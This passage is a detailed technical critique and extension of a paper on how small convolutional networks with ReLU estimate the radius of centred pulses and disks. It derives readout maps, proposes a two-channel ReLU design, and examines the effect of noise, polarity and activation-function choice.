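The network is also only moderately accurate. Even without noise, its error is nearly twice the limit. Part of the excess probably comes from the sloping sides of the peaks, which can cause errors of more than a pixel on the faintest pulses in the derivation's example network.

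The gap is wider with noise. An engineer could compare each signal with the 13 possible patterns and pick the closest. At the noise level of 10/255, a rough calculation suggests that this method would confuse neighbouring patterns in about one signal in twenty at the faintest contrast, and almost never at twice that contrast. Its error would stay close to 0.3 pixels, while the network's error is more than three times as large.

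The network is so sensitive to noise because, in the design, the positive bias that makes the drop visible also lifts the flat stretches above zero. ReLU then lets their noise through, and the readout map adds it to the estimate. For the example network, with b_h = 0.05, a gain of 1 and a pulse of radius 0.25, this noise alone causes an error of roughly 1.3 pixels at a noise level of 10/255.

That is more than the trained network's total error of 1.07, so training must have found weights that pass on less noise than the example's. Raising the bias is one way to reduce the noise. Doubling b_h relative to the gain halves the noise in the estimate, and the permitted range extends to almost twice the example's value. With a higher bias, however, the faintest pulses may no longer push the whole drop below zero. The suggestion to use the middle of the range came from a derivation without noise,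 and an engineer who included noise would probably have chosen a higher value.

### The unexplained oscillations

Proposition 1 does not account for the oscillations in the learned readout map, because its derivation assumes that the map doesn't vary over distances as short as the filter. The authors tentatively connect the oscillations with quantisation, where a continuous radius produces only a few distinct patterns of samples. For pulses, they speculate that the oscillating map partly causes the steps that appear in the estimates when there is little noise, but for disks they conjecture instead that quantisation and sampling cause the oscillations.

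The steps would occur even without the oscillations. Clean pulses come in 13 patterns, so any estimator that ignores brightness can output at most 13 different values, however smooth its readout map is.

The other conjecture is more promising, because the sampling lets the map oscillate. Suppose one adds a small number to every second readout weight and subtracts it from the weights in between. At the left edge of a pulse with contrast 0.4, the example filter gives 0.1, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1 at four neighbouring positions. These changes to the weights contribute in proportion to 0.1 − 0.2 + 0.2 − 0.1, which is zero. At the right edge, ReLU removes 0.05 at each of four neighbouring positions, so the contributions cancel there too. Away from the ends of the row, clean pulses therefore give the same estimates with or without the alternating pattern. The pattern also hardly affects the estimates when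 there is noise, because a filter whose right half is the negative mirror image of its left half removes anything that alternates from sample to sample.

The freedom to oscillate doesn't explain the oscillations, and the L2 penalty favours a map without the extra pattern. The oscillations may be left over from the random starting weights. *High-dimensional dynamics of generalization error in neural networks* (Advani, 2017) describes a "frozen subspace", a set of weight combinations that gradient descent never changes, in networks with roughly as many parameters as training examples, or more. The pulse network has far more examples than parameters, but they are all noisy versions of 13 patterns, so training might hardly change some combinations of its weights. Only the L2 penalty would shrink those combinations from their random starting values. Since training continued long after the error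 had settled, the penalty should have shrunk them to almost nothing unless it was very weak.

Another possibility is that the oscillations do something useful. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) includes an example with two inputs, one containing a signal plus a disturbance and the other only the disturbance. The best linear readout subtracts the second input from the first, so the second has a weight of −1 even though it contains no signal. Neighbouring outputs of the pulse network's filter share samples and therefore share noise, so a weight that looks pointless could be cancelling noise that enters through other weights. In that case the oscillations would be part of the network's method, and an explanation that treated them as meaningless would be wrong.

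The resolution runs can't distinguish between these explanations. At 256 samples, an edge still jumps from one gap between samples to the next, and the filter still spans five samples, so the surroundings of an edge look the same as before. But those runs have no noise, so any oscillations in their maps can't be there to cancel it.

To settle what causes the oscillations, one could train many networks from different random starts, both with and without noise. One would repeat this on pulses where each sample records the average brightness of its own small stretch, so that a moving edge changes the samples gradually. The next step would be to reverse the mirrored networks, bring all the networks to the same scale, and compare their readout maps. Oscillations that differed from run to run would come from the random start. If they were the same in every run and disappeared without noise, they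 would be cancelling noise. If they disappeared only with gradual edges, quantisation would be the cause.

The paper shows one trained network for each setting, but two of its authors did repeat runs in a companion study on signal recovery. There, Dagès and colleagues trained small single-channel networks 50 times at each learning rate. Many runs failed to converge or got stuck in a poor solution, depending on the random start, so the researchers scored only the best ten.

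A quicker test, using just one trained network, would be to replace its readout map with zeros on one half and the best-fitting straight line on the other, then measure the error again. If the error stayed at 1.07 pixels, the oscillations would not matter to the network's accuracy, whatever had caused them. If it rose, the designed map would be missing part of what the network had learned.

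## Why one filter fails when the pulse may be dark, and what repairs it

When the pulse is darker than its surroundings, the brightness falls at the left edge and rises at the right edge, so the filter's upward and downward peaks swap places. The drop of constant depth moves to the left edge, where the designed readout map is zero, and the peak that grows with the contrast moves to the right edge, where the weights are large.

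The example network then gives badly wrong answers. For a pulse with radius 0.1, brightness 0.3 inside and 0.7 outside, the right-hand peak rises 0.2 above the flat level. It is multiplied by a weight of 18.75, which adds 0.2 × 0.16 × 18.75 = 0.6 to the estimate. The result is 0.85, larger than any radius in the data. A dark pulse with radius 0.3 gets an estimate of 0.05, so wider dark pulses get smaller estimates.

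### No readout map fits both polarities

Let p = α|F − B|/2 be the height of a peak, and let c again be the part of the estimate that is the same for all pulses. For any readout map a that varies smoothly, the estimates are

bright pulse: R = c + 2Δ · [p · a(½ − r) − b_h · a(½ + r)]
dark pulse: R = c + 2Δ · [p · a(½ + r) − b_h · a(½ − r)]

The estimate for a bright pulse is independent of p only if a(½ − r) is zero, and the estimate for a dark pulse is independent of p only if a(½ + r) is zero. If both weights are zero, the output is c for every radius. Values of b_h outside the permitted range don't help, because they fail on bright pulses.

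Dagès and colleagues state in Proposition 2 that, under the same "mild assumptions" as before, a network with one channel, one ReLU convolution layer and a derivative filter cannot correctly estimate the radius of every centred pulse when pulses may be bright or dark. They are right to extend the result to higher-order filters, but their reason is that these filters fail even when every pulse is bright. The third-derivative filter [1, −3, 3, −1] is a counterexample, because it works for bright pulses. The extension therefore needs a different argument, which also shows what a repair has to achieve.

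Replace ReLU with any activation function σ. An upward peak changes the activated signal by σ(b_h + p) − σ(b_h), and a downward peak changes it by σ(b_h − p) − σ(b_h). A bright pulse has the upward peak on the left and a dark pulse has it on the right. If the network returns r for both pulses, the mean of the two estimates is also r. That mean is

c + Δ · [a(½ − r) + a(½ + r)] · G(p), where G(p) = σ(b_h + p) + σ(b_h − p) − 2σ(b_h)

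The mean can depend on the radius but not on the contrast only if G(p) has the same nonzero value for every peak height in the data. For ReLU, G(p) is p − |b_h| when p is larger than |b_h| and zero otherwise, so it is never a nonzero constant. A higher-order filter produces several peaks at each edge, but the sum of their terms also grows with the contrast once it is nonzero. One ReLU channel therefore fails with any filter whose entries add up to zero, as long as the readout map is smooth.

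The two estimates must also be equal. Their difference is proportional to a(½ − r) − a(½ + r), so the readout map must be symmetric about the middle of the signal.

### What training finds instead

The trained network's errors fit this analysis. When the data include both bright and dark pulses, its pixel error is 1.73 at a noise level of 10/255, 1.61 at 5/255 and 1.51 without noise. Removing the noise reduces the squared error by about a quarter, so most of the error must have another cause. For the network trained on bright pulses only, the reduction is about three quarters.

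The network has learned something related to the radius, although Dagès and colleagues conclude that it cannot learn the concept of a radius. Its error is 1.5 pixels, compared with 3.7 pixels for a constant guess, so it accounts for more than 80% of the variance in the radius. However, their plot of the test results shows that it often returns the average radius for pulses whose radius is far from average.

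One can calculate what that is likely to be, and how well any network of this form could do. A symmetric readout map with b_h = 0 gives the smallest squared error, and the estimate is then

R = ¼ + k · |F − B| · (r − ¼)

The network's estimate moves away from the average radius in the right direction, but by a distance proportional to the contrast. With the brightnesses drawn as in the paper, the mean contrast is about 0.46 and the mean squared contrast about 0.244, so the best k is 0.46/0.244, or roughly 1.9. The unexplained share of the variance is then 1 − 0.46²/0.244, or about 14%, which corresponds to an error of 1.4 pixels. The trained network's error is 1.51 pixels, so training has evidently come close to the best this structure allows.

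The formula also accounts for the estimates near the average. For a radius of 0.1, it gives 0.10 at a contrast of about 0.53, but 0.19 at the faintest contrast and almost 0 at a contrast of 0.9. The estimates near ¼ come from the faint pulses. In the authors' plots for disks, the estimate is also roughly linear in the radius at fixed brightnesses, with a slope that depends on those brightnesses.

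### A second layer that cuts off the other peak

The paper's first repair adds another convolution layer. The first layer keeps its derivative filter and small positive bias b.

The second filter multiplies everything by −1. With five entries, it has −1 in the centre and zeros elsewhere. The second bias is b again, so the whole operation on the first filter's output z is

ReLU(b − ReLU(z + b))

For the example pulse, with b = 0.05 and a contrast of 0.4, the values after the first ReLU are 0.05 on the flat stretches, 0.25 at the rising edge and 0 at the falling edge. Changing the sign and adding 0.05 gives 0, −0.20 and 0.05. The second ReLU turns the −0.20 into 0, leaving a signal that is zero except for a bump of height 0.05 at the falling edge. At a higher contrast, the −0.20 would be more negative, and ReLU would still replace it with 0.

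The bump lies at the right edge of a bright pulse and at the left edge of a dark one. Nothing later in the network distinguishes the two cases, so positions at the same distance from the middle need the same weight. The estimate is b_a + 2Δ · b · a(½ ± r), and setting it equal to r gives

a(½ + r) = a(½ − r) = (r − b_a) / (2Δ · b)

This map is V-shaped. With b_a = ¼, which again minimises the L2 penalty, the weight is −31.25 in the middle, crosses zero at ¼ and ¾, and reaches 31.25 at both ends. At a radius of 0.1 the weight is −18.75 on either side, so the bump contributes 0.05 × 0.16 × (−18.75) = −0.15 and the estimate is 0.10. The weight rises towards the ends because the response is now a bump, which adds to the estimate, whereas the drop in the one-layer design subtracted from it.

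The repair adds only six parameters, five filter weights and a bias, for a total of 45. The authors note that it may not be the only two-layer solution. They set the two biases equal, which puts the flat stretches exactly where the second ReLU begins to let values through, so noise in one direction gets through and noise in the other doesn't. A second bias slightly smaller than the first would leave some room for noise.

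### A sigmoid with high gain and a large negative bias

The paper's other repair keeps a single layer and replaces ReLU with a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off at both ends. The usual sigmoid is 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). To keep the algebra simple, Dagès and colleagues use a version that is 0 below −τ, 1 above τ, and rises in a straight line between them.

ReLU has one plateau, at zero. This sigmoid has two, so it can cut off high values as well as low ones. The aim is to put the upward peak on the upper plateau and everything else on the lower one, which requires

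b_h < −τ and α > 2(τ − b_h)/δ

The first condition puts the flat stretches on the lower plateau, and the downward peak is even lower. The second makes the gain high enough that even the faintest upward peak reaches the upper plateau. With τ = 2, as in the paper's figure, and b_h = −3, the gain must exceed about 50. For example, with a gain of 60 and a contrast of 0.4, the flat stretches are at −3, the upward peak at 12 − 3 = 9 and the downward peak at −12 − 3 = −15. The sigmoid turns these into 0, 1 and 0.

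The result is a bump of height 1 at the edge where the brightness rises, which is the left edge of a bright pulse and the right edge of a dark one. Reading off the bump's position again requires a V-shaped map, now with weights (r − b_a)/(2Δ).

The large negative bias is needed because the pulse may be dark. With b_h = 0 and a high gain, the upward peak goes to 1, the downward peak to 0 and the flat stretches to ½, whatever the contrast. This would be enough for pulses of one known polarity. But exchanging the two brightnesses reverses the sign of every deviation from ½, so if a bright pulse makes the readout layer add some amount to c, a dark pulse of the same radius makes it subtract that amount. The two estimates can be equal only if the amount is zero. In terms of the condition above, G(p) is 1 + 0 − 2 × ½ = 0 with b_h = 0, whereas it is 1 with b_h = −3. The responses at the edges must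 therefore be independent of contrast, and the upward and downward responses must also differ in size so that they don't cancel.

The authors say in a footnote that the sigmoid design generalises easily to higher-order filters. This holds for a continuous signal, but less well for 32 samples. The filter [1, −2, 1] produces upward peaks just outside a bright pulse and just inside a dark one. The peaks are therefore one sample farther from the pulse's middle when the pulse is bright, and a readout map used for both polarities is wrong by about half a pixel in one direction or the other.

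The paper reports no training runs for either repair, and there are two reasons to expect the sigmoid to be hard to train. First, a gain of 60 requires filter entries of about 15, compared with ¼ in the ReLU design. The L2 penalty discourages such large entries, and rescaling cannot avoid them, because doubling a sigmoid's input doesn't double its output. Second, the plateaux that remove the contrast have almost no slope. Once most values lie on them, a small change to the filter barely changes the output, so gradient descent has only a small gradient to follow.

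### Two ReLU channels with one filter

Dagès and colleagues leave open how to design networks with several channels. They observe that no single channel can be independent of the brightnesses for all pulses, and that the readout layer could combine channels so that their dependences cancel. But they consider such networks much harder to analyse and to design by hand. For pulses, however, two channels give a simple solution, which is not in their paper.

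Both channels use the same derivative filter, with biases b₁ and b₂, where 0 < b₂ < b₁ < αδ/2. The readout map of the second channel is the negative of the first channel's map. The readout layer then works on the difference

D(z) = ReLU(z + b₁) − ReLU(z + b₂)

where z is the filter's output. There are three cases:

- If z is at or above −b₂, both channels are active, z cancels and D is b₁ − b₂.
- If z is at or below −b₁, both channels are cut off and D is 0.
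- In between, D rises in a straight line from 0 to b₁ − b₂.

Flat stretches have z = 0, so they give b₁ − b₂. An upward peak of any height gives the same value and therefore disappears. A downward peak reaches below −b₁ even for the faintest pulse, so it gives 0. This leaves only a drop of depth b₁ − b₂ at the edge where the brightness falls.

The table shows a check of this for one bright and one dark pulse, with a radius of 0.1, a gain of 1, b₁ = 0.05 and b₂ = 0.01.

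| | Contrast +0.4 | Contrast −0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Filter output at left and right edge | 0.20 and −0.20 | −0.20 and 0.20 |
| Channel with bias 0.05 (flat level 0.05) | 0.25 and 0 | 0 and 0.25 |
| Channel with bias 0.01 (flat level 0.01) | 0.21 and 0 | 0 and 0.21 |
| Difference (flat level 0.04) | 0.04 and 0 | 0 and 0.04 |
| Readout weight at each edge | 23.44 and 23.44 | 23.44 and 23.44 |
| Contribution of the drop | −0.15 | −0.15 |
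| Estimate | 0.10 | 0.10 |

At a contrast of 0.8 the channels give 0.45 and 0.41 at the upward peak, and the difference is still 0.04. The readout weights follow from the same calculation as before. Because the response is a drop, the V is upside down:

a(½ + r) = a(½ − r) = (¼ − r) / (2Δ · (b₁ − b₂))

The first channel has these weights and the second has their negatives. An ordinary two-channel network with separate filters and readout maps has 77 parameters. Tying the filters and maps together, as this design does, leaves 40, one more than the original network has.

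The two-channel design also handles noise better. The one-channel network passes the noise on its flat stretches to the readout map, but taking the difference between two channels cancels this noise as long as z stays above −b₂. With b₂ = 0.01, z falls below that level at about three positions in ten. Raising the biases to 0.08 and 0.04 reduces this to about one in forty. As in the one-channel network, however, raising the biases also makes the drop smaller for the faintest pulses, and their estimates move towards the average.

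As functions of the filter's output, this design and both of the paper's repairs are ramps with a plateau at each end. The upward and downward peaks lie on different plateaux, and the flat stretches share a plateau with one of the peaks. The conditions also agree, because dividing the sigmoid's bias and its two bends by the gain turns the paper's inequalities into the requirement that the ramp start beyond zero and end before δ/2, which is the condition on b₁ and b₂ for a gain of 1.

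Two ReLUs are also the fewest that can produce this shape, because a ramp between two plateaux has three straight pieces. *Understanding Deep Neural Networks with Rectified Linear Units* (Arora, Basu and colleagues, 2016) proves that a network with one hidden layer needs at least n − 1 ReLUs to produce a function of one variable made of n straight pieces.

The two channels could instead have opposite filters, so that one responds positively where the other responds negatively. Large image networks seem to do something like this. *Understanding and Improving Convolutional Neural Networks via Concatenated Rectified Linear Units* (2016) reports that the first-layer filters of AlexNet, an image classifier, tend to form pairs of nearly opposite filters. The proposed explanation is that ReLU erases negative responses, so a network needs both filters to keep the information. In the pulse network,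 an opposite pair with equal biases fails, because readout weights that remove the contrast from the estimate also cancel everything else. An opposite pair works if the biases are positive and unequal. With a bias of 0.05 on one filter and 0.01 on its opposite, the readout weights are the same as in the table.

### Whether training would find the two-channel design

Even when a suitable set of weights exists, gradient descent may not find it. In *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks*, Sandbrink, Martinelli and colleagues (2026) trained small "student" networks to reproduce the outputs of "teacher" networks. A student with at least as many neurons as its teacher can always match it perfectly, so any remaining error is a failure of training. They found that the success rate depends strongly on how the teacher's neurons are arranged.

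Their analysis of two ReLU neurons is the closest to the two-channel design. It assumes no biases, unlimited data and readout weights that are always at their best values. If the teacher's two readout weights have the same sign, training always succeeds. If they have opposite signs, training can end in a local minimum, a solution that no small change improves, where both student neurons copy the same teacher neuron. The more similar the directions of the two teacher neurons, the more starting points lead to such a minimum.

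The two-neuron analysis suggests that the two-channel design is hard to find, because its readout signs are opposite and its filters are identical. This is only suggestive, since the analysis leaves out biases and, apart from those signs, the design's channels differ only in their biases. The design also needs closely matched filters for the upward peaks to cancel. At full contrast the peak is 0.5 high, so a 1% difference between the gains leaves 0.005, an eighth of the depth of the drop. A network whose filters are only roughly alike therefore gets little of the benefit.

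In the paper's multi-channel runs, which use disks, trained networks with 4 and 16 filters still fell well short of networks given only one polarity. An easy test would be to train two-channel networks on pulses, starting from many sets of random weights and also from the designed weights. If training stayed at the designed solution but rarely reached it from other starts, the obstacle would be finding the solution. Sandbrink and colleagues found that a higher learning rate for the readout weights and a lower one for the hidden neurons' biases raised the success rate for every kind of teacher they used.

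### Are more plateaux better?

Dagès and colleagues argue from the comparison between ReLU and the sigmoid that activation functions with more plateaux make small networks more expressive, because each plateau can map different inputs to the same output. They ask whether a function with many more plateaux, such as a sine, might be better than ReLU for neural networks in general.

The argument is sound for the step from one plateau (ReLU) to two (the sigmoid). Because pulse data is bounded, the weights can be scaled so that only the sigmoid's lower bend matters, which lets it do whatever ReLU does. The sigmoid can also handle both polarities, which one ReLU channel cannot. But the number of plateaux matters less than whether the network can place the right values on them, and a third would add nothing for this task. If the flat stretches lay on the middle step of a staircase with equal steps,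 the upward and downward responses would cancel, as they do for the sigmoid with zero bias.

A sine has no plateaux in this sense, because it is level only at single points, at the top and bottom of each wave. The contrasts in the data range from 0.2 to 1, so the highest peaks are five times as high as the lowest, and no gain puts them all at the same level. In the condition for handling both polarities, G(p) is 2 sin(b_h) · (cos p − 1), which changes with p. Therefore a single-channel sine network with a smooth readout map, the paper's own example and one suggested by the pulse task, cannot solve that task exactly either.

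Sines are useful where the irrelevant change is periodic. Huang and Li (2025), in *Provable Benefits of Sinusoidal Activation for Modular Addition*, consider networks that add m whole numbers and keep the remainder after division by q. Adding q to the sum doesn't change the answer, just as adding 2π doesn't change a sine. They prove that two sine neurons with biases can solve the task for every m, whereas a ReLU network without biases needs at least (m − q)/(q + 2) neurons. They trained networks on sums of up to 19 numbers and tested them on sums of up to 811. With enough training data, the sine networks remained almost perfect, while the ReLU networks fell to chance level. In both modular addition and the pulse task, the change that leaves the answer the same also leaves the activation function's output the same. For pulses that change is a stretch in brightness, so the activation function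 needs a plateau.

A very expressive activation function also has drawbacks. Yarotsky (2021), in *Elementary superexpressive activations*, proved that a network of fixed size with sine and arcsine activations can approximate any continuous function as closely as desired by changing only its weights. Even a small network of this kind can therefore behave in arbitrarily complicated ways, with the extra information stored in the exact values of the weights. This would remove the main reason for studying a small network. Huang and Li also warn about generalisation, because with unbounded whole-number inputs, a sine with a single adjustable frequency can fit any yes-or-no labels on arbitrarily many well-chosen points.

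Sine networks can also be difficult to train. *Neural Networks Fail to Learn Periodic Functions and How to Fix It* (2020) points out that shifting a sine's input by 2π gives the same function, which creates infinitely many local minima. The study that the authors cite for their suggestion, *Implicit Neural Representations with Periodic Activation Functions* (2020), successfully used sine networks to represent images and videos, but that success depends on carefully chosen starting weights. When *Representing Sounds as Neural Amplitude Fields* (2026) tested such networks on audio without this initialisation, they failed to converge.

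Dagès and colleagues concede in a footnote that ReLU has advantages, since it is fast to compute and its slope is either 0 or 1. Training a deep network multiplies the slopes of many layers together, so slopes well below 1 can shrink the training signal to nothing and slopes above 1 can make it explode. The two-channel design keeps the advantage of ReLU's slope. Its difference D is flat on both plateaux, but on the upper one each ReLU still has a slope of 1, so training can adjust the two filters.

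Experiments on a larger network give some evidence about which flat stretches help. In *Stronger Normalization-Free Transformers*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2025) replaced an image classifier's normalisation layers, which keep the values inside a network in a standard range, with functions of different shapes. Training failed with an unbounded straight line, but the same line with a plateau at each end reached an accuracy of about 82%. A flat stretch in the centre did harm. With tanh, an S-shaped function, accuracy fell from 82.5% to 81.1% when the flat stretch ran from −2 to 2, and training failed when it ran from −3 to 3. A sine reached 81.6%, compared with 82.6% for the best S-shaped curve in the same test. These functions replaced normalisation, not the network's activation functions, so the results bear on the lesson only indirectly, but they do count against the idea that more flat regions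 are better wherever they lie. Chen and colleagues explain that most values in their network lie near zero, where a flat stretch erases small signals. In the pulse network, most values near zero are background, which the flat stretch is meant to erase.

The activation functions in current large language models have not moved towards more plateaux. *PowLU* (Jiang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the prevalent choice is SwiGLU, which approaches zero for large negative inputs and grows roughly like the square of large positive ones. That growth can destabilise training, especially with low-precision arithmetic, so some developers cap it. *PowLU* proposes a function that grows more slowly, for numerical stability rather than to remove irrelevant differences. Squared ReLU is also still used, and it has a plateau only on the negative side. In *Training nGPT* (2026), the training losses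 of language models with squared ReLU and with SwiGLU differed by up to about 1%.

Arora and colleagues' theorem suggests why large networks can do without extra plateaux in each activation function. A ramp between two plateaux takes two ReLUs, and each further plateau takes two more. Two more ReLUs are a small addition to a layer with thousands of neurons, but the pulse network has only one at each position.

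## From pulses to disks, and from one filter to sixteen

Dagès and colleagues repeated their experiment in two dimensions, on grey images of 32 by 32 pixels with a disk at the exact centre. The radius and the two brightnesses follow the same rules as for pulses, and the program again adds blur and noise. Astronomers face a similar task when they measure the sun's radius in nearly centred images. The network that Dagès and colleagues cite for this task has ten convolution layers and three fully connected ones, which makes it far too large to explain weight by weight.

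Like the pulse network, the disk network applies one edge filter, then ReLU, then a readout map with one weight per pixel, but its filter is two-dimensional. If the filter is 5 by 5, as the five entries of the pulse filter suggest, the network has 1,051 parameters, 1,024 of them in the readout map. Training again used 10,000 examples and an L2 penalty, but plain stochastic gradient descent replaced Adam.

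The error for bright disks is 0.68 pixels, compared with 1.07 for pulses at the same noise level. The paper's explanation is that the extra dimension gives the network more pixels over which to average out the noise. But an image also contains more information about the radius. As a disk grows, it takes in pixels at many different distances from the centre, so the radii in the data produce 65 patterns of pixels instead of 13, and the limit set by the sampling falls from 0.3 pixels to about 0.1. The disk network's error is roughly seven times its limit, compared with less than four times for the pulse network.

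### A scan line and a quarter of the perimeter

The filter trained on bright disks points along a diagonal. The large readout weights all lie on one side of the centre, in the bottom right of the image. They are positive near the centre and negative in a broad arc farther out, with a thin ring of zeros in between. The weights along a line through the centre in the filter's direction resemble those of the pulse network.

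A circle's radius can be calculated from its width, perimeter or area, so Dagès and colleagues asked which of these the network had learned to use. They concluded that it combines two. The network measures the position of the edge along one direction, as it does for pulses, and reduces the noise in this measurement by repeating it across a cone around that direction. The cone extends about π/4, or 45°, to either side, and within it the weights are roughly the same at a given distance from the centre, so the network adds up its response along about a quarter of the perimeter.

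A short derivation, which is not in the paper, can test this reading. It makes the same idealisations as the one for pulses and holds only for disks much larger than the filter. Let φ be the angle between the filter's direction and the line from the centre to a point on the edge. The filter measures how brightness changes along its own direction, so its response weakens as the edge turns away. For a bright disk, the response on the side with the large weights is

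−(α(F − B)/2) · cos φ

and on the opposite side it is the same with a plus sign. Adding b_h and applying ReLU gives a drop of constant depth only where the response is below −b_h. For this to be true of even the faintest disk, the angle has to satisfy

cos φ > 2b_h/(αδ)

This inequality defines the usable cone. Outside the cone, the depth of the drop depends on the contrast, so the readout weights there should be close to zero. With b_h in the middle of its permitted range, the cone extends 60° to either side and covers a third of the perimeter. Narrowing it to 45° on either side requires raising the bias from 0.05 to about 0.071 for a filter with a gain of 1.

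Now let φ₀ be the half-angle of the cone in radians. The drop is a curved strip of width 2Δ and length 2φ₀r, so a larger disk has a longer drop. If a(r) is the weight at distance r from the centre, and c is again the part of the estimate that is the same for all disks, the estimate is

R = c − b_h · 2Δ · 2φ₀r · a(r)

and setting it equal to r gives

a(r) = (c − r) / (4Δ · b_h · φ₀ · r)

The extra r in the denominator makes the weights steep near the centre and nearly level farther out. A straight line works for pulses but would fail for disks, because with weights proportional to ¼ − r throughout the cone, the drop's contribution would be proportional to r(¼ − r), which is the same for radii of 0.10 and 0.15. The resemblance to the one-dimensional map can therefore only be approximate, unless the large weights occupy a strip of constant width instead of a cone.

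If c were zero, the weight would be the same negative number everywhere in the cone, and the estimate would be the length of the arc multiplied by a constant. The trained map changes sign, so the network does not measure the perimeter this way. One reason is the L2 penalty, since a constant map has a sum of squares nearly four times that of the best map, which has c = 0.4/ln 9, or about 0.18. With this value of c, the ring of zeros should lie about six pixels from the centre, or somewhat farther out if the smallest disks, for which the derivation breaks down, are excluded. The average radius is eight pixels. For pulses, the zero falls exactly at the average radius.

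The penalty also explains the shape of the cone. The task fixes only the sum of the weights along each arc, and as Dagès and colleagues observed, the sum of squares is smallest when those weights are equal. A narrower cone allows a higher b_h, which makes the weights smaller, but it also spreads them over fewer pixels. The best compromise satisfies φ₀ · tan φ₀ = ½, which gives 37° to either side. With a cone of 45°, the sum of squares is only 5% larger. The angle that Dagès and colleagues read off their picture is thus close to the one that minimizes the penalty.

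One could check all this on the trained network with a few measurements:

- Multiply each weight in the cone by its distance from the centre and plot the result against that distance. The derivation predicts a straight line, whereas weights that were themselves linear would give a parabola.
- Read the filter's bias and gain, calculate the cone from them, and compare it with the region of large weights.
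- Find the distance at which the weights cross zero.
- Read the final bias. It should be about 0.35, well above the mean radius of 0.25, because the negative outer arc covers a large area and lowers the estimate for every disk.

The small weights on the other side of the centre are harder to explain. They form rings that alternate between positive and negative. The authors do not fully understand these rings but conjecture that they come from the pixel grid. The rings may also correct errors that depend on contrast, such as those from the sloping sides of the peaks, because the response on that side grows with the contrast. Averaging along the arc can't remove such errors because they affect the whole arc alike. If the rings do correct them, setting the rings to zero should increase the error mainly for faint disks.

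### One filter for bright and dark disks

When the disks may be bright or dark, the error of the one-filter network rises to 2.62 pixels. Dagès and colleagues take this as another sign that ReLU isn't flexible enough, but a network with the same structure could have a much smaller error. It could use the compromise that is best for pulses, in which the estimate moves away from the average radius by a distance proportional to the contrast. Without noise, its error would be 1.4 pixels, and noise should matter less for disks than for pulses, where the trained network reached 1.73.

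The trained map has the right general form for this compromise. It is symmetric about the centre, with negative weights inside, positive weights outside and a ring of zeros at about eight pixels. In this network the ring has to lie at the average radius, regardless of the penalty. The fault may lie in a few numbers. According to the paper, many estimates equal the average radius, whether the disk is small or large. A negative filter bias would have this effect, because ReLU would then remove the entire response to a faint disk. In a rough calculation that treats disks like pulses, a cut-off at a contrast of 0.3 would remove the response to a quarter of the images and give an error of 2.6 pixels. A readout map at about a third of its best strength would give the same error, but few estimates would then equal the average exactly. The filter bias would show which explanation is closer to the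 truth, but the paper doesn't give it.

The proof that one ReLU channel cannot handle both polarities does not carry over to disks either. A pulse has only two edge points, while a disk has a whole arc on each side, along which the response varies as cos φ. The readout map can exploit this variation. Suppose b_h is in the middle of its range, so the cone is 60° to either side, and both sides of the centre have weights proportional to

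- −0.73 up to 30° from the filter's axis, and
- +1 between 30° and 60°.

On the side where the response is upward, each weight multiplies a response proportional to cos φ, and the total is zero at every contrast. On the other side, the drop has the same depth everywhere, so the weights add up to a positive sum. Only the drop contributes to the estimate, and because the map is symmetric, it does not matter which side the drop is on. Scaling the weights with r as before gives the correct radius for both bright and dark disks.

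This solution works only on clean images with a fine grid. The weights nearly cancel, so they have to be several times larger than in the design for bright disks, and they would pass on roughly nine times as much noise. On an average disk, 30° of arc is only about four pixels long, less than the width of a 5-by-5 filter. So one filter is still not enough in practice at the paper's settings, but the reason is noise and resolution, not the shape of ReLU alone.

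### What four and sixteen filters learn

Dagès and colleagues also trained networks with 4 and 16 filters side by side. Each filter has its own readout map, and the final estimate is the sum of all the channels' contributions. No channel can be switched off for a particular image.

| Pixel error | 1 filter | 4 filters | 16 filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bright disks only | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Bright and dark disks | 2.62 | 1.77 | 1.75 |

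When both polarities occur, going from one filter to four removes more than half of the squared error, but going from four to sixteen helps very little. With bright disks only, the extra filters make almost no difference.

The learned filters fall into a few types. At least half of the filters in every network are edge filters, positive on one side of a straight line and negative on the other. Others have only positive entries, so they average the brightness. Their entries are much smaller than those of the edge filters, by several orders of magnitude in the networks trained on both polarities, and their readout weights are also much smaller. A third type has only negative entries, also very small. Brightness is never negative, so the output of such a filter is negative unless its bias raises it above zero, and ReLU may then set it to zero for every image. Such a channel gets no training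 signal, and the L2 penalty shrinks its weights. This is probably why a few filters have entries smaller than a billionth in magnitude.

With both polarities, the averaging filters are paired with dartboard-like readout maps, positive in the centre and negative in the corners. The authors note that the disk always covers the centre and never reaches the corners, so these regions contribute a fixed pattern of additions and subtractions. The authors could not work out how this refines the estimate. If ReLU lets everything through, an averaging channel can contribute only a multiple of the background brightness plus the signed contrast times some function of the radius. Swapping the two brightnesses reverses the sign of the second term, so the channel can't cancel these networks' error, which depends on the size of the contrast and is the same for bright and dark disks.

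In the 4-filter network trained on both polarities, all the edge filters point along nearly the same line, and in the 16-filter network they cluster around two perpendicular lines. The networks trained on bright disks also have two perpendicular clusters. This surprised the authors, who expected random directions because a disk looks the same from every angle. They suggest that small deviations from one direction recover fine detail, while very different directions recover only coarse information.

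For bright disks, the perpendicular clusters may have a simpler explanation. One filter covers a quarter of the perimeter, so filters pointing both ways along two perpendicular lines could cover all of it without overlap. This should reduce the effect of noise considerably, but the error falls only from 0.68 to 0.64, so either the networks do not use the whole perimeter or noise is no longer the main source of error. The second is plausible because a quarter of an average disk's perimeter is already more than twelve pixels long, and averaging over a dozen independent scan lines would reduce the noise part of the pulse network's error from about 0.9 pixels to less than 0.3.

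The two-channel design for pulses may explain why so many filters point the same way in networks trained on both polarities. It uses the same edge filter twice, with different biases and with readout maps that are symmetric and opposite in sign. The edge filters of the trained networks also come with two kinds of symmetric map, one positive at the periphery and negative near the centre, and the other roughly the reverse. Dagès and colleagues find it far from obvious why both kinds exist and suspect "a compensation mechanism of some sort", and in the two-channel design the compensation is exact.

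The trained networks may thus contain an imperfect version of this design. One could test this by pairing channels with opposite maps and checking whether their biases differ and both lie between 0 and αδ/2. One would also compare the strength of each filter multiplied by its map, since these products have to match closely. Small differences in direction do little harm, because they raise the response on one side of the cone and lower it on the other.

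The authors' plots of each channel's contribution fit this idea but don't prove it. With the radius held at ten pixels, the estimate should be the same for every pair of brightnesses, so its graph should be flat. Adding channels makes it flatter, but not completely flat. Some channels contribute almost nothing, and others slope in a direction the authors call contrary to intuition. If the channels work by cancelling one another, each should depend strongly on brightness, and some must slope the "wrong" way.

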